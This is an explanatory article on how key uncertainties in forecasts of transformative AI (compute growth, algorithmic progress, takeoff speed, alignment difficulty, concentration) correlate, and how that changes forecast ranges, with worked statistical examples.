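# Hidden correlation among the key uncertainties in forecasts of transformative AI

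## The five uncertainties and what correlation between them means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when it will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and how much danger it will bring. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are called timelines. No single data series is enough to answer any of these questions, so forecasters break each question into smaller uncertain quantities, estimate each quantity and combine the results.

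Five uncertain quantities come up repeatedly in these forecasts: growth in computing power, algorithmic progress, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty, and concentration. Each can serve as a crux, meaning an uncertain question whose answer would change a person's forecast or decision. If the quantities move together, there are fewer than five independent uncertainties. Someone who learns that computing power will grow quickly may then also know much about algorithmic progress, and a forecast that treats the two as unrelated will be too confident or not confident enough.

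### The five quantities

Growth in computing power is the rate at which AI developers add specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, describes computing power, or "compute", as a frontier laboratory's main input. Forecasters treat its growth as a key uncertainty because larger training runs have produced more capable models, so a stall in the supply of chips would delay transformative AI.

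Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power yield a more capable AI. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithmic progress is a key uncertainty because it may matter more than hardware. In most simulations behind the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, software accounts for most of the progress toward human-level general AI.

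Takeoff speed is the time from one stated level of AI ability to a much higher one, so an estimate means little without both levels. The AI Futures Project measures from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports the project's estimate for this stretch as 1.5 years at full speed. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the project's published forecasts for the stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, instead defines takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. Takeoff speed is a crux because a short takeoff leaves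 governments and safety researchers little time to notice a problem and fix it.

Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on it, as do decisions about how much to spend on safety research.

Concentration is the degree to which a few companies or countries hold AI capability or computing power. It is a crux because the leader's margin limits how long it can slow down before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how countries could verify restraint in AI development, uses an illustrative scenario in which the follower trails by six months, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe at that speed is 75 percent. The scenario combines several of the five uncertainties, so a reader who expects takeoff to last five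 years has to decide whether to change the six months and the 75 percent too.

### Four kinds of link

Two quantities are definitionally dependent when one is calculated from the other or sets a bound on it. A forecaster who expects the Automated Coder in 2035 cannot also expect an AI in 2032 that can do everything the Automated Coder does and more. This link follows from the definitions, so evidence about chips or algorithms cannot weaken it.

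Two quantities are causally dependent when one drives the other or a third factor drives both. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a direct link between compute and algorithmic progress. In its model, algorithms improve faster when developers devote more compute to experiments, and more slowly as new ideas become harder to find. A slowdown in compute growth therefore limits the size of training runs and also delays the discovery of better methods. The strength of this link depends on the paper's stated assumption that experiments, rather than research labour, are the bottleneck. If human or AI researchers could compensate for a shortage of chips, algorithmic progress would depend less on compute. An investment boom is an example of a common cause, because it pays for both chips and researchers and so raises compute and algorithmic progress without either driving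 the other.

Belief correlation is a pattern in opinions in which forecasters who give a high answer to one question tend to give a high (or low) answer to another. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, came to the subject through a survey of climate experts. Respondents who expected severe damage from warming and had little confidence in current efforts against it were more opposed to geoengineering. Heninger had expected the reverse, since people who think the present course is failing should be more open to alternatives. Heninger guessed that respondents first settle on a general feeling of doom and then base their answers to particular questions on it. Heninger suspected the same habit in AI, across nine questions that include timelines, the abruptness of takeoff, the difficulty of teaching values to an AI, and the difficulty of governing AI research. Heninger bases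 this suspicion on a "vague impression" and grants that some pairs of answers ought to be correlated.

Shared error shows up only afterwards, when forecasts of different quantities turn out wrong in the same direction at the same time. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a 2023 simulation of AI development, originally gave 2040 as the date for human-level general AI. Computing power and algorithmic progress then both advanced faster than its makers had expected. The AI Futures post reports that, with the newer data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If one quantity had advanced faster than expected and the other slower, the errors would have partly cancelled.

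Forecasters who correctly understand a causal link between two uncertainties will show it in their answers, so a correlation between their beliefs may reflect knowledge. It could equally come from temperament or from having read the same few essays, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

### Across people, within one person, and in the world

Suppose that fifty people expect a fast takeoff and hard alignment, and another fifty expect a slow takeoff and easy alignment. Across the hundred people, the correlation between forecasts of takeoff speed and alignment difficulty is close to 1. But if none of them would change their estimate of alignment difficulty on learning that takeoff will be faster than they expected, the correlation within each person's own uncertainty is zero.

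The reverse can happen too. A hundred forecasters might all give the same best guesses for takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, so their opinions show no correlation because they don't vary, while every forecaster believes that a fast takeoff would make alignment much harder. The two kinds of correlation can also have opposite signs. Heninger notes that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, seems to regard short timelines and fast takeoff as anti-correlated. That view is about which outcomes are likely to occur together, and it is compatible with a population in which most people with short timelines also expect a fast takeoff.

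Correlation in the world is harder to establish, because transformative AI will probably arrive only once, so nobody can plot takeoff speed against alignment difficulty across many arrivals. A claim about this kind of correlation is a claim about mechanism, for example that algorithmic progress would also slow if a treaty halved the growth of computing power. Experiments, history and economic reasoning can all provide evidence about such a claim. A survey of opinions provides evidence only to the extent that the respondents know something about the mechanism.

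Pooling forecasts combines the two correlations among opinions. If a decision-maker gives every forecaster equal weight, the covariance of the pooled forecast is the average covariance within individuals plus the covariance between the individuals' best guesses. In the example of the two camps, the within-person part is zero and the between-person part is large, so the decision-maker ends up with a strong correlation that no individual forecaster believes in. This can be reasonable, because news of a fast takeoff would be evidence that the pessimistic camp had understood AI better, and its view of alignment would then deserve more weight. But if each camp's opinions go together because of mood rather than insight, the decision-maker's correlation reflects that mood.

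### The correlation coefficient

The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how closely two quantities move together. For each case, we measure how far each quantity is above or below its average, in units of standard deviation (the typical size of such a distance), and multiply the two results. The average of these products is r, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the two quantities rise together in an exact straight-line relationship. At −1, the relationship is equally exact, but one rises as the other falls. At 0, they have no straight-line relationship.

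A moderate correlation is weaker than it sounds. At r = 0.5, if one quantity is one standard deviation above its average, the best linear guess for the other rises by half a standard deviation, but 87 percent of its original spread remains. At r = 0.8, 60 percent still remains.

The coefficient can also miss relationships that are not roughly linear. Suppose AI development were most dangerous when one company is far ahead or when dozens are racing at about the same level, and safest in between. The correlation between concentration and danger could then be near zero even though the two are strongly related.

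### Two ways to count independent variables

A table of ten pairwise correlations among five quantities is hard to take in, and statisticians have looked for ways to reduce it to a single count of how many independent variables would behave like these five. Two methods are common, and they give different answers.

The averaging count starts from the fact that averages of independent things are steadier than the things themselves. Take n variables, each with variance s², where every pair has correlation r and all face the same way, so that a high value has the same bearing on the forecast for each. The variance of their average contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s², all divided by n². That simplifies to

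variance of the average = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

An average of m independent variables has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

averaging count = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied information sources whose errors depend on one another and found the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". The bounds are low because, as the number of variables n grows, the equivalent number of independent variables approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between each pair. At r = 0.5, a thousand variables average out no better than two independent ones.

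Equal correlation between every pair is a strong assumption, but Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) point out in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that it arises naturally when a single common factor moves every variable to the same degree and each variable adds independent noise of the same size. Then r is the share of the variance that comes from the common factor. For AI, one possible common factor is how hard advanced AI is to build. Diebold and colleagues also proved that when correlations differ from pair to pair, the variance formula still holds on average across all groups of a given size, with r replaced by the average covariance divided by the average variance.

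The eigenvalue count uses the whole pattern of correlations. Picture the possible values of five quantities, each scaled to a variance of 1, as a cloud of points in five dimensions. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, written L, are the variances of that cloud along its own principal axes, and they always add up to five. If the quantities are uncorrelated, the cloud is equally wide in every direction and each eigenvalue is 1. If they move in lockstep, the cloud collapses onto a line, with one eigenvalue of 5 and four of 0. The count is

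eigenvalue count = (sum of L)² / (sum of L²),

which gives 5 in the uncorrelated case and 1 in lockstep. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial on such measures, describes it as the number of uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance that would match the data's entropy, a measure of how evenly variance spreads over the axes.

If five variables all have pairwise correlation r = 0.5, their correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and four of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The eigenvalues sum to 5 and their squares sum to 10, so the eigenvalue count is 5²/10 = 2.5. The averaging count for the same variables is 5/3, or about 1.7. For n variables with equal correlations, the eigenvalue count is n / (1 + (n − 1)r²). The averaging count has r in place of r², so it is lower whenever r is between 0 and 1.

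| Correlation between every pair (r) | Averaging count | Eigenvalue count | Entropy variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

These values of r are illustrative and do not come from data on AI forecasts. The last column uses a version of the measure based on Shannon entropy, which Del Giudice recommends for general use and which gives less weight to the largest eigenvalue. At a correlation of 0.2, five variables amount to fewer than three or to nearly five, depending on the measure.

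The averaging count suits a forecaster who adds up five considerations into a single judgement of how worried to be. It concerns only the variables' average, which retains the common factor in full. The eigenvalue count covers every direction in which the future could vary, so it suits someone planning for different kinds of future. When the correlations are equal and positive, the averaging count equals the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Del Giudice calls this index extremely conservative and advises against it for most purposes.

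Only the averaging count requires all variables to face the same way. Two variables with a correlation of −0.5 have an averaging count of 4, more than the number of variables, because their deviations tend to cancel. Their eigenvalue count is 1.6, and it stays at 1.6 if someone reverses one of the scales. The direction of the concentration variable is open to dispute. One analyst may score a single dominant company as dangerous because it gathers power in few hands, while another may score it as reassuring because it means less racing. Their averaging counts will then differ on the same data.

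Estimating the count from real data introduces two opposing biases. Del Giudice shows that small samples make the eigenvalues look more spread out than they are, which lowers the count, while noisy measurement weakens correlations, which raises it. A survey of thirty experts with vaguely worded questions would have both biases.

### What happens when forecasters ignore correlation

Correlation between uncertainties changes how wide a forecast range should be. Suppose a forecaster measures growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), so that growth in hardware and growth in algorithmic efficiency add, and puts a standard deviation of 1 OOM on each. The variance of the total is 1 + 1 + 2r, where r is the correlation between them. If the two are independent, the 90 percent range extends 2.3 OOMs either side of the middle. At r = 0.5 it extends 2.8, so a forecaster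 who assumed independence has drawn the range too narrow. At r = −0.5, as might happen if money for chips came out of the research budget, it extends only 1.6, and the independent range is too wide. For a difference between two quantities, such as the lead of AI capabilities over safety methods, positive correlation narrows the range instead. Wrongly assuming independence can also cause errors when a forecaster multiplies a chain of probabilities.

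Ignoring correlation also leads people to count evidence twice. Suppose someone gives early arrival of transformative AI a 10 percent chance, then reads two expert reports, each three times as likely to appear if early arrival is coming as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the chance should rise to 50 percent. If the second expert only drew on the same benchmark graph as the first, the second report adds nothing, and the chance should rise only to 25 percent. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies the general problem of aggregating opinions from experts who share information.

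The overlap between experts is often large. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available cues plus some noise. In this model, two experts agree more when there are more cues, when they weight the cues alike, and especially when the cues correlate with each other. Experts who never speak to each other can therefore still agree closely. The correlations between experts that the paper collects from earlier studies range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

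Using data from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, Diebold and colleagues estimated that different economists' errors correlate at 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and at 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts for the coming quarter reduces the squared error to 84 percent of a single forecaster's, and averaging fifteen reduces it only to 82 percent. These figures describe correlation between people forecasting one quantity, not shared error across several quantities, but the arithmetic is the same. Economists can measure this correlation because results come in every quarter, whereas forecasters of transformative AI have no comparable series of outcomes.

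A third problem affects scenario grids. If each of the five quantities has a high and a low setting, there are 32 combinations. When the quantities are independent and each setting is equally likely, every combination has a probability of about 3 percent. If they instead follow bell curves with r = 0.5 between every pair, the combination with all five high has a probability of one sixth, and so does the one with all five low. (Each variable can be modeled as its own random draw minus one common draw, so all five are high only when the common draw is the lowest of six.) The twenty combinations that split three to two make up most of the grid but have a probability of only 1.7 percent each, so a planner who gives every combination equal attention devotes most of it to unlikely ones. Stronger correlations make these combinations rarer still, and a definitional link between quantities can make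 some of them impossible.

Heninger suggests testing how separate the nine questions are by randomly choosing a pessimistic or optimistic answer to each, then trying to write a plausible future that fits them all. If most random combinations yield a believable story, the questions are more separate than they appear from people's answers. If nobody can write a believable story for a particular combination, the questions may be linked, or the writers may just have lacked imagination.

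### Monte Carlo simulation and correlated draws

Many quantitative forecasts of AI rely on Monte Carlo simulation, in which the modeller runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and collects the results into a range. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 samples of the parameter values for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model.

To draw a value for an input, the software first picks a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It treats that number as a cumulative probability and looks up the matching value of the input. In an example from Vose Software's *What is Monte Carlo simulation?*, 0.53 becomes 15.9 because 53 percent of that input's distribution lies below 15.9. If the software picks a new random number for each input, the sampled inputs are independent, even if the modeller believes they are correlated.

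To make inputs move together, the modeller first writes down a correlation matrix, a table with one coefficient for each pair. For two inputs, say compute growth and algorithmic progress with r = 0.8, the software can draw one number from a standard bell curve and build the other as

0.8 × the compute draw + √(1 − 0.8²) × a fresh draw.

If the compute draw is 1.5 and the fresh draw is −0.5, the number for algorithmic progress is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. On the bell curve, 1.5 is the 93rd percentile and 0.9 is the 82nd. The software then takes the 93rd percentile of the modeller's distribution for compute growth and the 82nd percentile of the one for algorithmic progress. Each input keeps its own distribution, even if it is lopsided, and high values of the two tend to occur together.

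A copula is a rule that links the inputs' percentiles without changing any input's own distribution. The one just described is the Gaussian copula. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) lists copulas and Monte Carlo simulation among the established techniques it proposes for modelling AI risk. The choice of copula can matter a great deal when modelling catastrophes, because the Gaussian copula links extreme values only weakly, while other kinds make extremes coincide more often at the same overall correlation.

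Commercial risk software commonly correlates inputs by rank instead. It draws values for each input separately, then reorders them so that their ranks match those of a set of correlated scores. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* explains that the statisticians Iman and Conover took these scores from the bell curve because the resulting scatter plots looked natural, whereas correlating the raw ranks gave plots pinched in the middle and fanned out at the ends.

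Five inputs need ten correlation coefficients, one for each pair, and in AI forecasting most of them would have to come from judgement. The coefficients also have to be consistent with one another. If A moves closely with B, and B with C, then A and C cannot move in opposite directions. Five quantities also cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. If every pair has the same correlation, it cannot be below −0.25. Guesses made one pair at a time can break these limits, and the usual fix is to substitute the nearest valid correlation matrix, which changes some of the guesses.

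A model's results can be correlated even when its inputs are drawn independently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws its inputs this way, but both of its central ratios depend on the same input, a growth rate for research effort based on staff numbers at frontier laboratories. A high draw for that rate moves both ratios in the same run. This correlation comes from the model's equations, and whether it also holds in the world depends on whether research effort affects both processes as the equations assume.

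## Compute growth and algorithmic progress

Forecasts of AI capability often start from an identity:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on progress beyond human-level AI, puts the growth of computing power per dollar at 1.5× a year, of spending at 2.5× and of algorithmic efficiency at 3×. Multiplied together, these give 11.25× a year, which the paper rounds down to 10×. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the rates add, with 0.18 from hardware, 0.40 from spending and 0.48 from algorithms, or about one OOM a year in total. The hardware and spending figures imply that physical compute grows 3.75× a year. In the largest training runs it has grown somewhat faster, by about 5× a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

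Any correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress has to come from how researchers measure them or how AI companies produce them. An identity that multiplies two quantities does not make them correlated, just as a rectangle's area is its length times its width whether or not long rectangles tend to be wide.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Researchers have to infer software efficiency indirectly. They measure how well a model performs, estimate how much compute went into training it, and credit algorithms with any improvement the compute does not explain. The usual measure is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that took 100 units of compute last year takes 25 this year, software efficiency has grown 4×.

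Most forecasters have used the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. In the formula, prediction errors shrink as a model gets more parameters and training data, and each parameter and piece of data counts for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating that rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000× gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million times. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues also note that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

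*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies the subtraction to a different measure of performance. The time horizon, devised by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI can complete half the time. The paper's formula is

algorithmic progress = (growth of time horizon ÷ sensitivity) − growth of training compute,

where the sensitivity, about 0.454, is the number of OOMs by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by one OOM and the algorithms stay the same. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 0.52 OOMs a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 1.14 OOMs of effective compute. If training compute grew by 0.6 OOMs, algorithms account for the other 0.54, or 3.5× a year, which is the paper's central estimate.

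If training compute had really grown by 0.8 OOMs a year, the remainder would fall to 0.34. Such an error is realistic because companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Any overestimate of one term produces an equal underestimate of the other, so the two errors have a correlation of −1 as long as the performance trend and the sensitivity are right. This dependence is definitional, and it means forecasters know the sum better than its parts. An analyst who takes a high figure for compute from one source and a high remainder from another may count the same progress twice.

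An error in the sensitivity also changes the sum. At a sensitivity of 0.6, the same trend in time horizons would require only 0.86 OOMs of effective compute a year, leaving 0.26 for algorithms. The paper estimated the sensitivity from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and its 95 percent interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.9× to 37× a year.

Another problem with the estimate by Ho and colleagues is that their formula assumes every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that companies can test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for. If companies with better algorithms also use more data, the formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If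 they use less data, because they can beat their competitors without it, the formula overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate is 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and dataset size gives an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 gives 93 percent.

In controlled experiments, performance responds to extra data about nine times as strongly as the fitted formula implies, which suggests that the bias could be large. Taken at face value, this would make algorithmic progress nine times slower, with a halving every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch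 AI's 2026 review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess in that review is still higher than the original estimate, at about 10× a year with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×, though it covers post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, which the 2024 study left out.

### Gains that depend on scale

Adding OOMs assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, removed its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most features saved less than half the compute, and all of them together saved less than 90 percent.

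They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformers' advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at an easy performance target to 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352× gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. A later change in how developers balance model size against training data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a million times smaller, the total might be only 20×.

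The 2023 figure extrapolates a very long way, from experiments of at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and fewer for LSTMs, to runs of about 10<sup>22</sup>. It is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930×, about twice the revised figure. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust, because it still holds if the difference between the two networks' scaling rates is 25 percent larger or smaller.

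If this is right, part of measured algorithmic progress comes from compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. Compute in this series grows 4.1× a year, or 0.61 OOMs, which produces 0.21 OOMs of measured algorithmic progress without any new invention. Each OOM of compute therefore adds about 0.35 OOMs of algorithmic progress, and this part of algorithmic progress would slow in proportion if compute growth slowed.

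Progress at a fixed small scale is slower but clearly above zero. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) analyses a public competition to train a small language model to a set performance as fast as possible on eight chips. With model size and data fixed, the entries imply gains of about 1.6× a year since 2019. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven published model designs and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, well short of the product of the two, so combining separately measured gains can overstate total progress.

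Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. Companies can buy better data, so some of this progress may follow spending more closely than it follows research.

Two further estimates, based on recent models, are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common capability scale. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. The table shows how much the estimates depend on what researchers measure.

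| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, data and design, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Fixed small model and fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5× |
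| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Common scale across many benchmarks | 6× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

### Experiments need compute

AI companies use much of their computing power to try out ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 percent. Small experiments use less compute but can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI).

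*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* states the link described earlier as an equation:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>.

Here A is software efficiency, E is the compute available for experiments, β reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. In this model, halving compute growth eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress, so the time horizon also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the paper projects that AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

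The evidence for this link is weaker than the equations suggest. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models shows that time horizons lengthen steadily with training compute when the algorithms stay the same, but it does not test whether more experiments produce better algorithms. The historical record is little help, because compute and time horizons both grew at nearly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which could have happened whether or not one drove the other. In the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research staff, chips and software efficiency all triple each year.

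### Can researchers replace experiments?

A company short of chips could hire more researchers to design better experiments and waste fewer. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which companies raise compute per researcher when researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, so plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, and complements if it is below 1, so the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

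Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which means the two are strong substitutes. Their other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because they reason that a realistic test needs more compute as the leading models grow. It gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

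Neither figure is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and assumed that it was always one third of training compute. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. The version based on frontier experiments is more vulnerable to this error, because a fixed ratio makes the number of such experiments constant by assumption. The baseline is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

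The answer will matter more if AI systems take over much of the research, since labour would then be plentiful while experiments would still need chips.

### One budget for chips and researchers

Even if more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, a fall in investment could slow compute and algorithms together. An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds researchers to that paper's model. If compute growth halves while hiring continues as before, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. That calculation uses a growth rate of 1.6× a year for OpenAI's staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures of 2× to 3× for staff at leading laboratories, but even if staff tripled every year, the fall would be about 40 percent. If hiring slows in step with compute, the fall is 50 percent again.

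Compute growth and algorithmic progress could plausibly slow together because the same budget pays for both. Cunningham and colleagues report that company revenues have grown about 3× a year but that spending still depends mostly on outside investment. A loss of confidence among investors could therefore cut chip orders, hiring and data purchases in the same year. Their model also includes a slower loop, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. A good year for algorithms would then raise compute growth in later years.

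### Better algorithms and the demand for chips

Better algorithms could raise or lower demand for chips. If a new method halves the compute needed for a task, total demand for chips rises if customers more than double their use of AI and falls if they increase it by less. The effect on training budgets is also ambiguous. Whitfill gives the example of a company whose algorithms are so good that it can release the leading model with a modest amount of data. If it cares only about being ahead, it has no reason to scale up further. But the companies with the best algorithms may also have the largest datasets, because both depend on engineering skill. Whitfill does not settle which effect is stronger.

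### Evidence that the two can vary separately

The training competition that Gundlach analysed shows that software can improve when model size, data and hardware are fixed. Some of the winning tricks probably work only for small models, but at least some efficiency gains do not need larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose without much growth in training compute over the year before its February 2026 review. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do.

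Evidence from an earlier period is weaker. The growth of training compute jumped around 2018 and 2019, as companies began to build much larger language models. Ho and colleagues compared algorithmic progress before and after a series of cutoff years, and found a pronounced speed-up only for the cutoff at the start of 2017, before that jump. We would expect this if compute growth and algorithmic progress varied separately, although the test was too weak to rule out a modest response of algorithmic progress to compute growth.

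DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer working with fewer chips. Chinese companies have much less computing capacity than American ones, yet DeepSeek came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. The shortage of chips may have given it more reason to look for efficient methods. But Epoch AI suggests that DeepSeek may also have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, some of its efficiency came from compute that another company had paid for.

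The correlation between compute and algorithmic progress can differ depending on whether it is measured across developers or over time. In a given year, the companies with the fewest chips may show the fastest gains in efficiency, because they can copy methods that richer companies discovered through expensive experiments. This may be one reason why MIRI finds such high rates for catching up with existing capabilities. If compute growth slowed everywhere, the companies that copy would have fewer new discoveries to draw on, and their progress would slow too.

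### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that transformative AI needs 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than today's systems have. A forecaster expects compute growth to add 0.6 OOMs a year and algorithmic progress to add 0.5. The forecaster's uncertainty about each rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and both rates stay constant until the gap closes.

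The combined rate averages 1.1 OOMs a year, so the median wait is 6 ÷ 1.1, or about 5.5 years, whatever the correlation r. The spread does depend on r, because the variance of the combined rate is 0.08 + 0.08r by the earlier formula for the sum of two growth rates.

To get an 80 percent range, the forecaster takes the combined rates 1.28 standard deviations below and above 1.1 OOMs a year and divides 6 OOMs by each. If the rates being combined are independent, the standard deviation is 0.28, so the combined rate ranges from 0.74 to 1.46 OOMs a year and the wait from 4.1 to 8.1 years.

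| Correlation between the two rates | Combined growth, 80% range (OOMs a year) | Years to cross 6 OOMs, 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.94 to 1.26 | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| 0 | 0.74 to 1.46 | 4.1 to 8.1 |
| +0.35 | 0.68 to 1.52 | 3.9 to 8.8 |
| +0.8 | 0.61 to 1.59 | 3.8 to 9.8 |

Correlation affects the late end of the range most. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.8 makes the early end about four months earlier and the late end more than a year and a half later. The chance of waiting longer than ten years rises from about 4 percent to 9 percent.

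The +0.35 row uses the scale effect found by Gundlach and colleagues. When the two rates have equal spreads, the correlation equals the OOMs of algorithmic progress gained per extra OOM of compute. A forecaster who accepts the model in which experiments alone drive algorithmic progress would use about 0.95 instead.

A negative correlation is appropriate when a forecaster trusts the overall trend in capabilities but does not know how much of it came from compute, because errors in the two rates should then offset each other. Most forecasters are also uncertain about future changes in investment and chip supply. If half the variance comes from dividing up past progress, with a correlation of −1, and half from these future changes, with a correlation of +0.8, the overall correlation is −0.1. A simulation that draws the two rates independently would then give nearly the right range of dates.

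A forecast that treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute would give the wrong answer about a chip shortage. Suppose compute growth falls from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. If algorithmic progress continues at 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing the 6 OOMs takes 7.5 years. If each lost OOM of compute also reduces algorithmic progress by 0.35 OOMs, it takes 8.6 years, and if the reduction is 0.95 OOMs, it takes 11.7.

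## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: timelines and takeoff speed

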